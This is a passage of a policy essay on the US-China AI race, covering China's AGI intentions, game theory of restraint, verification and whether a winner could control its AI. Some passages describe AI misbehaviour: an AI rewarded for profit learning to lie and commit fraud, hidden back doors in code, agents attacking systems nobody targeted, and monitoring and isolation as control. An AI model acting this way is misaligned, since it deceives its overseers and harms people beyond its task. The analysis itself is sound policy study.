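The courts have split over the designation. In August a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

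Both sides of the regime argument can use this case. A Chinese company could hardly refuse its government in public, sue it and win in one court. But the Pentagon's demand covered only lawful uses, so the supplier's contract ruled out some domestic surveillance that the law did not. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. It is also fair to object on democratic grounds to letting a company decide, and Anthropic itself argues that elected governments should be responsible for shaping AI.

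The appeals court majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The armed forces may see an AI's ability to refuse orders as a defect, but it could also guard against tyranny by replacing the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

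### Whether the risks are equal

Current Affairs rejects as childish the division of countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. It cites the US invasion of Vietnam, the US overthrow of foreign governments, the US wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the US seizure of Venezuela's president, and argues that China has no comparable record of aggression. It concludes that the United States can't be trusted with this technology either.

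Hawks reply that the risks are still unequal, because courts, elections and a free press constrain an American leader but not Xi Jinping. With obedient AI, a Chinese ruler would only have to keep the power the Party already has, while an American president would first have to defeat those institutions.

That reply is convincing about rule at home, but less so about conduct abroad, because foreigners can't vote in American elections and American courts rarely stop wars. American public opinion sometimes protects foreigners, and it was one reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the atomic bomb. But it did not prevent the wars on the magazine's list.

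The domestic checks also depend on people. Courts have no army, and their rulings bind the executive because officials carry them out. If AI can replace reluctant soldiers, it can also replace reluctant civil servants. The gap between the regimes could therefore narrow as AI gets stronger, unless Congress writes limits into law and developers build them into the systems beforehand.

Racing could increase the overall risk that the winner uses AI to lock in its power if it makes an American lock-in more likely. As an invented example, suppose the US has an 80% chance of reaching AGI first and China has a 20% chance. If China's rulers would lock in their power in 80% of Chinese wins, and an American faction would do so in 10% of American wins, the overall risk is 24%. If racing raises the American chance of winning to 90%, the risk falls to 17%. But if the secrecy and haste of the race also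 double the chance of lock-in after an American win to 20%, the risk rises to 26%. With these figures, racing reduces the risk only if the chance of lock-in after an American win stays below about 18%. A single state project could make that harder because it would put the most powerful AI under one chain of command.

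## Whether China is racing to AGI

The fear of an authoritarian lead is a reason for the United States to race only if China might actually take the lead. Hawks and their critics disagree about whether China is even trying to build AGI, partly because they use the words differently. Zilan Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. She suggests that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. People often run four questions together:

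- Do Chinese companies want to build AGI?
- Does the Chinese state direct them to?
- Does Beijing want to dominate the world with it?
- Would Beijing start racing if Washington did?

Hawks make different claims about whether China is racing to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI", which is true only if the state is already directing a race. Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* is conditional on the CCP waking up to AGI, so it could be true even if Beijing is doing nothing special today.

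Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on Beijing wanting AGI, because the CCP has jurisdiction over Chinese labs and could use a model that a company had built purely to make money. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, its own model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it. Brose's and Senator Banks's arguments depend only on the claim that China's military wants better AI. But anyone who argues that a Chinese victory would endanger other countries must also assume a substantial chance that Beijing would use its lead against them.

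### What the companies want

Several leading Chinese labs openly say that they want AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate staged in early 2025 between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic, collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's ultimate goal. Others were less enthusiastic, including Robin Li of Baidu, who said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

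The evidence has become stronger since then. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites leaked remarks from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that suggest Liang is as committed to AGI in private as in public. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on AI that improves itself. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese lab Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

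Some of this talk is marketing. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, set out his vision of AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. It is more informative to look at what the labs do. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, gives two cases:

- **MiniMax**, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code.
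- **The Shanghai Innovation Institute**, a state-backed lab, built a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement. An analyst who searched Chinese announcements for that phrase would have missed both.

Many Chinese researchers also expect a different route to AGI. They want to give a model sight as well as language, teach it to predict how the physical world will respond to its actions, and put it in a robot. The model would then keep learning from the results of the robot's actions. This takes much longer than having software write better software. Qian suspects that they hold this theory partly because China is short of advanced chips and good at making robots. If the theory is right, American labs may be racing towards the wrong goal. If it is wrong, Chinese labs still have the coding agents they are building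 for commercial reasons, which would let them follow the American route.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson interviewed, considers himself an outlier in thinking that Chinese firms are more focused on AGI than most people believe. He describes them as fast followers who expect the American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first. A company can follow this strategy without believing that it will win, as long as it stays close enough to copy whatever works.

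At least four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they are racing to AGI. That gives Anthropic a reason to worry about them, but it does not support Helberg's claim about China as a whole.

### What the state directs them to do

The 2024 commission report's top recommendation was a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the report gives no evidence that China is racing to AGI. Its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always while recommending that the US build it. The report also refers repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and in one sentence defines AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

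The report's technical mistakes, such as confusing two OpenAI products, don't matter much, because its claim about China could still be right. Its lack of good evidence for that claim matters more. Congress set up the commission to study China, and if its members had found good evidence that China was racing to AGI, they would have put it in the report recommending that the US do so.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has set out the contrary view, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) and in testimony to a House committee a month later. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI but want AI as a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries. In his testimony, which Brookings published, he describes three things that China is concentrating on:

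- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs have less computing power than their American rivals, so they design models that use less of it. Many of their models switch on only a fraction of their internal parameters for each word they process, for example, and some store their weights as less precise numbers.
- **Adoption.** Many labs publish their model weights for anyone to download. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones.
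- **Physical industry.** The Chinese company Unitree reported making over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China already had 2,027,200 factory robots at work in 2024, against 393,700 in the US, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

State policy mostly fits this description. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the initiative aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, which China could do without having the world's best model.

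Beijing's new five-year plan, released in March 2026, is harder to interpret. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the last plan, and includes a promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used it in 2023, an article in the Party's newspaper explained it as AI that can do several tasks. Qian thinks this reading no longer works because the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models". But she describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's summary.

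The plan uses much stronger language about chips, calling for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls. Chan compares the state's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Beijing is treating chips as a national emergency, and it has not yet treated AGI that way. A hawk can reply that Chinese labs lack chips more than anything else, so a government that secretly wanted AGI would start there too. That is true, but a government that wanted cars, phones and missiles free of American suppliers would also start with chips.

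State funding is similarly ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. America's four largest cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. The bank's programme must also cover robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. China has since set up a $138 billion national venture fund, whose main targets include AI for robots.

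ChinaTalk's believer argued that China would build giant computing clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic answered that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among many smaller sites, many of them underused. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. Since then, the five-year plan has brought policy somewhat closer to the believer's view, but there is still no sign of a central project to pool the country's chips and researchers.

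### What Beijing wants AI for

Chinese leaders clearly want AI to make their country more powerful. Anthropic reports that strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) see "intelligentization", or building AI into the armed forces, as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American military. The PLA is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. This is good evidence for Brose's argument but weak evidence that China is racing to AGI, because software can coordinate a drone swarm without being generally intelligent.

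The most recent American case for a deliberate Chinese strategy is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the CCP published in November 2026. They found that the PRC distributes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in order to make other countries dependent on its technology. They offer several kinds of evidence:

- The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for Chinese open-source AI to gain "international influence".
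- Scholars at a state institution wrote of pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology.
- State investment funds and subsidised computing help developers to keep offering their models at a loss.
- Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so a model that was free to adopt may later become expensive to keep.

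The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

Beijing therefore probably wants foreign users to depend on Chinese AI, but it is less clear how much of the strategy the state planned. Labs short of chips and money have good commercial reasons to give models away, as Chan points out, and the government may simply have backed something that was already working. A phrase like "international influence" could appear in almost any country's industrial policy.

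The strategy is also odd for a government that hopes to dominate the world with AGI, since such a government would want to keep its best models to itself. The committees' findings therefore support the fear of economic leverage much better than the fear of conquest. A hawk might answer that openness suits a country that is behind and that China would abandon it once it took the lead. Anthropic thinks that Chinese labs are already starting to keep their best models proprietary, and the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

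Official Chinese statements from 2026 emphasize keeping AI under control more than using it to gain dominance. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July by calling for open-source development and for AI that always stays under human control. He also opposed overly broad definitions of national security, a complaint about American export controls. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took Xi's presence as a sign that AI had become a core part of China's geopolitical strategy.

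In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence service, warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political security. In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article did not call for slowing down.

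These statements can't be taken at face value, because a government planning to dominate the world would be unlikely to say so at a conference and could easily use peaceful language instead. But Xi's speech isn't evidence of a hidden plan either. The *Qiushi* article is more interesting because it was addressed to the Party's own members. It suggests that people close to the leadership have begun to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Aschenbrenner predicted this sort of awakening, but a government that takes AGI seriously might decide to be careful with it instead of racing.

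### Whether American racing would start a Chinese race

Critics also object that the hawks may bring about the race they warn of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the story of a race takes hold. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Another critique, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), maintains that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many people who talk about Chinese dominance stand to benefit from doing so.

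According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Scale AI and Palantir both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative Pentagon contracts. But Chinese labs have become more open about their ambitions since these critiques began, so the evidence no longer comes only from Americans with a financial interest.

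The objection is easy to understand from Beijing's side, since a Chinese planner who took seriously both the commission's proposal and Aschenbrenner's talk of "complete dominance" would have good reason to start a Chinese project. Aschenbrenner's predictions reached Chinese readers in an August 2026 Sina Finance column, 余 (2026), *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"). The predictions it explained included a mobilisation of chips and power that would begin a technological contest between states. The column is not an official statement, though, and doesn't show that anyone in government acted on his predictions.

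The history of China's chip industry is better evidence. Chan argues that two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the Chinese state. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily. The Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip fund both began years before the restrictions on AI chips. Chan himself traces the effort back decades, so both can be right. The restrictions probably made an existing ambition much more urgent.

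So far, however, American talk of a race has not led Beijing to launch an AGI project, even though American officials have restricted China's access to chips since 2022 and openly called for a US project since 2024. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't take the talk seriously. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the US government has not consistently acted as though it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese leaders would find it harder to ignore an actual American Manhattan Project for AGI than a recommendation for one.

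Aschenbrenner expects the CCP to take AGI seriously whatever Washington says. He thinks it will be alarmed by AI progress itself, such as the automation of software engineers, rapidly rising revenues and a growing belief that AGI is close. Much of this has happened, and Beijing has paid more attention since. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, reacting to the American model Mythos Preview rather than to a speech, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". A faster American race would produce more models like that one, so it could also add to China's alarm.

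### Planning for what China could do

Hawks also reply that the US should plan for what China is able to do rather than what it currently intends, because a leader can change his mind quickly, while power plants and chip factories take years to build. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He therefore wants the US to act as if it will face an all-out Chinese effort. Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, adds that a country that starts late may have to take bigger risks to catch up.

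This is a reasonable principle, but it works only if capability estimates are accurate. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and used it to justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

China can also plan for the worst that the US could do, and with more justification, because it is behind in computing power and knows that some influential Americans want a decisive advantage. If both governments plan this way, they may end up racing even though neither wanted to.

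The important question is how much the American choice changes China's. Suppose that we score the outcomes by how bad they are for the United States:

| | China doesn't race | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The US doesn't race** | 0 | 10 |
| **The US races** | 2 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but many hawks would accept their order. The worst outcome is being unprepared for a Chinese race, and racing alone is also somewhat bad because it is dangerous and expensive. Suppose China has a 30% chance of racing if the US holds back and a 70% chance if the US races. Holding back then has an expected loss of 3 and racing has one of 4.8, so the US should hold back. If the chances are instead 80% and 90%, the expected losses are 8 and 5.6, so the US should race.

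A hawk and a critic could therefore agree that China isn't racing today, and on how bad each outcome would be, but still disagree about policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's side thinks American behaviour greatly affects whether China races, while Aschenbrenner thinks it has very little effect because China will probably race anyway.

The example also treats racing as a single choice, when some ways of preparing are much less provocative than others. Improving an American lab's security makes it harder to steal from but gives Beijing no new reason to fear an attack, while a state project that promises complete dominance does give it one. The self-fulfilling objection is therefore a good argument against such a project, and against boasting about it, but hardly an argument against improving lab security.

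### Evidence that would separate the views

ChinaTalk suggested two signs of a change in Chinese policy: the government or major investors rapidly centralising resources, and a change in what they say in public. Qian's findings are a reason to trust the first sign more, because Chinese labs can do the same work as American ones while calling it something else.

American chip sales could provide a test. If approved Chinese customers receive large numbers of H200s and pool them in a few very large training clusters, a chip shortage was probably holding them back, as the believer claimed. If they mostly use the chips to run chatbots and factory software, the sceptic was closer to the truth. Outsiders would need to know what each cluster was doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

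Other useful evidence would be where the $138 billion fund spends its money and whether the labs keep publishing the weights of their best models. If the state told the labs to stop publishing them, made rival companies share researchers and chips, and put a senior official in charge of AGI, it would be hard to keep describing China's interest in AGI as mere curiosity.

The timing of Chinese spending matters most for the objection that race talk is self-fulfilling. If spending jumps after an American announcement that brings no new capability, the critics will have good evidence that race talk provokes a race. If it jumps after a powerful new model appears in a politically quiet period, Aschenbrenner's explanation will look more plausible. The talk and the models have advanced together since 2022, so we can't yet tell which of them Beijing is responding to.

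## Why hawks expect agreed restraint to fail

If neither government wants a race, supporters of racing have to explain why an agreement to avoid one would fail. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a government would accept limits on AI for the sake of safety only if it took superintelligence very seriously. But such a government would also see that its economic and military position was at stake, and it would be tempted to cheat.

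### Breakout

In arms control, "breakout" means a dash to build forbidden weapons before the other side can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout would be too easy with AI. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could sign a treaty, start a secret crash programme and win. Even a country that did not want to cheat might do so because it feared the other was already cheating.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which cut the American and Soviet arsenals but left each side with thousands of warheads. If both sides have 3,000 and one secretly builds 300 more, its arsenal grows by only 10% and the other side can still destroy it in retaliation. If both had agreed to keep none, the same 300 would give the cheater a nuclear monopoly. He therefore considers an agreement that leaves thousands of warheads stable and complete disarmament unstable. He thinks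 a ban on superintelligence would be like complete disarmament, because a side that kept to the ban would have nothing to counter one that broke it.

He argues that disarmament is also unstable when technology is changing fast, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. They then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not cap. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

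The naval treaty is a poor example of breakout, though. Japan left openly, with two years' notice, and a battleship takes years to build, so its rivals had time to respond. A secret AI programme might leave rivals much less time. The treaty also lasted 14 years. An AI agreement could be worth having even if it collapsed far sooner, since Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

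A side that breaks the agreement gains a head start equal to the time its rival takes to notice and restart its own programme. If noticing takes four months and restarting takes two more, the head start is six months. That is enough to win the race if a six-month lead is decisive, but not if winning takes a two-year lead. The breakout argument is therefore strongest on Aschenbrenner's most extreme forecast, a rapid intelligence explosion in which a lead of months is enough. If AI improves more slowly, an agreement could survive if cheating is caught early.

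### Which game the two sides are playing

A simple game shows what the hawks and their critics disagree about. The United States and China each choose restraint or racing. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The US restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The US races** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

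Suppose a country that races while the other restrains gets 5, because it wins a decisive advantage. The US then does better by racing whatever China does, getting 5 instead of 4 if China restrains and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 4 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to restrain is worthless unless something punishes cheating.

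Now suppose racing alone pays only 3, because an uncontrolled AI may ruin the winner too. If China restrains, the United States does better by restraining as well. If China races, the United States should still race. The right choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that China restrains:

- Restraint pays 4*p* on average.
- Racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*.

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means China must be more than two-thirds likely to restrain. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will restrain only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

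*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It accepts the hawks' assumptions that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational, but tries to show that racing is still a mistake because even the winner might not benefit. A technology that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would also frighten rivals into attacking first and give whoever ran it at home the means to overthrow a democracy.

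In their own example, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 1 from mutual racing, 2 from racing alone and 0 from restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to restrain. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That follows from their numbers, but those numbers are as invented as the ones in the table, and include the assumption that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a race.

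Katzke and Futerman also say they take no position on how likely loss of control is. I don't think they can avoid taking one, because the payoff from racing alone depends on it. Suppose a controlled victory is worth 5, mutual restraint is worth 4, and both an uncontrolled AI and losing to China are worth 0. A 10% chance of losing control lowers the average payoff from racing alone to 4.5, which is still better than mutual restraint. The chance has to exceed 20% to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If extinction counts as much worse than losing, say −10, about 7% is enough. The chance of war or a coup would lower these thresholds further.

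A hawk who is confident that the United States can control what it builds can therefore reject the paper's conclusion without any error in logic. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is 30% should see the race as a different game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

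Agreed restraint also requires both governments to believe that mutual restraint is better than racing alone. If Washington values racing alone at 3 but Beijing values it at 5, Beijing will race, and Washington should then race too. So Chinese leaders as well as Americans have to become more worried about losing control, and each side has to know that the other is worried. The warning in the Party's journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion is encouraging, but one article doesn't establish a shared understanding.

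Aschenbrenner compares AI safety treaties to climate treaties, which he thinks have gone badly even though they should have been far easier. But a country that keeps burning coal gets all of the cheap energy and suffers only a small part of the damage, whereas a country that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the first victims. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

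In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider equally bad. They build it despite the risk of human extinction because holding back seems more dangerous. An agreement would change their minds if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

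### Checking that the other side complies

Inspection could make an agreement work even if the hawks are right that racing alone is worth 5. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, and that the other side then starts racing too, so both get 2. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement is now worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from keeping it. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side still has to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will keep the agreement. If the chance of catching a cheat rises to 80%, about 22% confidence is enough. The cheat has to be caught before its head start becomes decisive, so inspectors who are certain to find a secret programme after a year may be useless if six months is enough to win.

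An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn other secrets that make the country less safe. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is rare. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout a country and that soldiers and civilians use in the same way. AI in general is such a technology, and Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for it would probably fail.

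They are more hopeful about verifying limits on superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. Governments could keep their military AI in separate buildings, so that inspectors would not have to go near it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips could add to the satellite evidence.

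This argument was more convincing in December 2024, when Katzke and Futerman made it. AI companies now run huge data centres for paying customers, so an inspector learns very little from finding one. The same chips can serve a chatbot, train its successor or run thousands of AI agents doing research on better AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

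Measuring the speed of research is harder still. METR's team could not determine how much progress at Anthropic had accelerated, even with the company's cooperation. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese or American lab could expect much less help. A limit on the number of chips in use would be easier to check than a limit on how fast AI may improve, but it would not limit improvements in algorithms.

Those algorithms are also what a lab would least want an inspector to see. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the essential recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call. If so, an inspector could give away much of the American lead without copying any files.

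Amodei's answer starts domestically. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors already do at some banks, and he calls this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. It could show that inspection is practical. But an American company can choose evaluators it trusts, and Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

### Winning first and then offering a deal

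Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits, and China would have nothing to gain by holding out for more because it would know that it could not catch up. He models the bargain on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building weapons, with American military power behind the bargain.

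But the United States had not defeated the Soviet Union when the two negotiated that bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They mainly wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb, and both kept their own arsenals. The treaty also accepted China as a nuclear power. It is a better precedent for cooperation between rivals that can still hurt each other than for a winner dictating terms.

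China would also have to believe the promise of non-interference, and a stronger United States would find it harder to make that promise credible. Once the United States had complete dominance, nothing would stop a later president from breaking the promise. It would be more credible if China kept a means of retaliation, such as a nuclear force that American AI could not disable, or had its own advanced AI, but then American dominance would not be complete.

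The period before the offer is dangerous too. A country that expects permanent defeat may decide that sabotaging or attacking its rival's data centres is less risky than waiting. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and an early deal is partly meant to prevent them. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how close the Americans were, or thought it could still win. In the last case, the United States no longer has the comfortable lead the plan requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

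Anthropic favors a more modest version of bargaining from strength, which avoids some of these problems. It also wants to negotiate from a large lead, but it would not delay safety talks until a final victory. China would still have something to bargain with, and the United States would have less need to convince it that resistance was hopeless.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have been negotiating about AI while competing over it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade negotiations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington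 valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments avoid inspection because it gives rivals this kind of insight.

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI next to the Chinese government's version. Both versions describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

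Even these short texts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

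A hotline could still prevent a disaster. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If such a swarm hit a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an act of war unless it quickly got a believable explanation. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, so neither side has a limit to break.

The November talks went a little further. Before flying to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions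 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended.

Neither promise is much of a handicap in the race, and Bessent said he saw no conflict between human control of military AI and competition for supremacy. Limits on capabilities would be a greater handicap. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's call may be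 sincere, but a country that is behind also has an interest in slowing the leader.

Amodei applauds the hotline and wants the United States to pursue safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Events in November suggest that it can do both, at least for small agreements. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and the leaders still agreed on military AI.

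Export controls would also make a larger agreement safer for the United States, because a country with fewer chips gains less from a secret crash programme. But they do nothing to reassure China that the United States, which has far more computing power, won't run a secret programme of its own. Relaxing the controls may not win much from China either, since Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy. To get China to agree to real limits, Washington would probably have to accept limits on its own labs that China could check.

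## Whether the winner could control what it builds

Hawks would rather win the race than trust an agreement to stop it, but winning helps a country only if it can control the AI it has built. An AI system is controllable if the people who build it can make it do what they intend and can stop it.

### What the advocates expect

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem. The usual method of controlling AI when he wrote was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what the AI does and training strengthens whatever they rated well. This works only while the raters understand what they are rating. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a back door, and so can't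 penalise the AI for adding one.

Trial-and-error training may also teach an AI things that nobody intended. Aschenbrenner gives the example of an AI that developers train to run a business by rewarding it for making money. It may learn to lie and commit fraud, because both can be profitable. The developers would want to add limits such as "don't break the law", but they don't yet know how to do this reliably for a system whose work they can't follow.

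His plan has two stages. Researchers first align systems that are somewhat smarter than people, which means giving them the goals and limits their developers intended. He expects this to be achievable with a mixture of partial methods, such as tools that detect when a model is lying and AI assistants that point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Millions of these systems then work out how to align their far smarter successors. In case alignment fails, he also wants to cut the computers off from outside networks and have other AI systems watch for misbehaviour.

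The weak point is the handover between the stages, when people would have to rely on AI systems for safety research before they were sure they could trust them. Aschenbrenner thinks the jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year. He is optimistic about the technical problem but much less optimistic that anyone will manage the transition competently, and he concedes that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan". He also expects armed forces to build these systems into their operations within a few years, because a country that refused would be at the mercy of one that didn't. The race could therefore push governments to hand military power to AI systems before they knew they could take it back.

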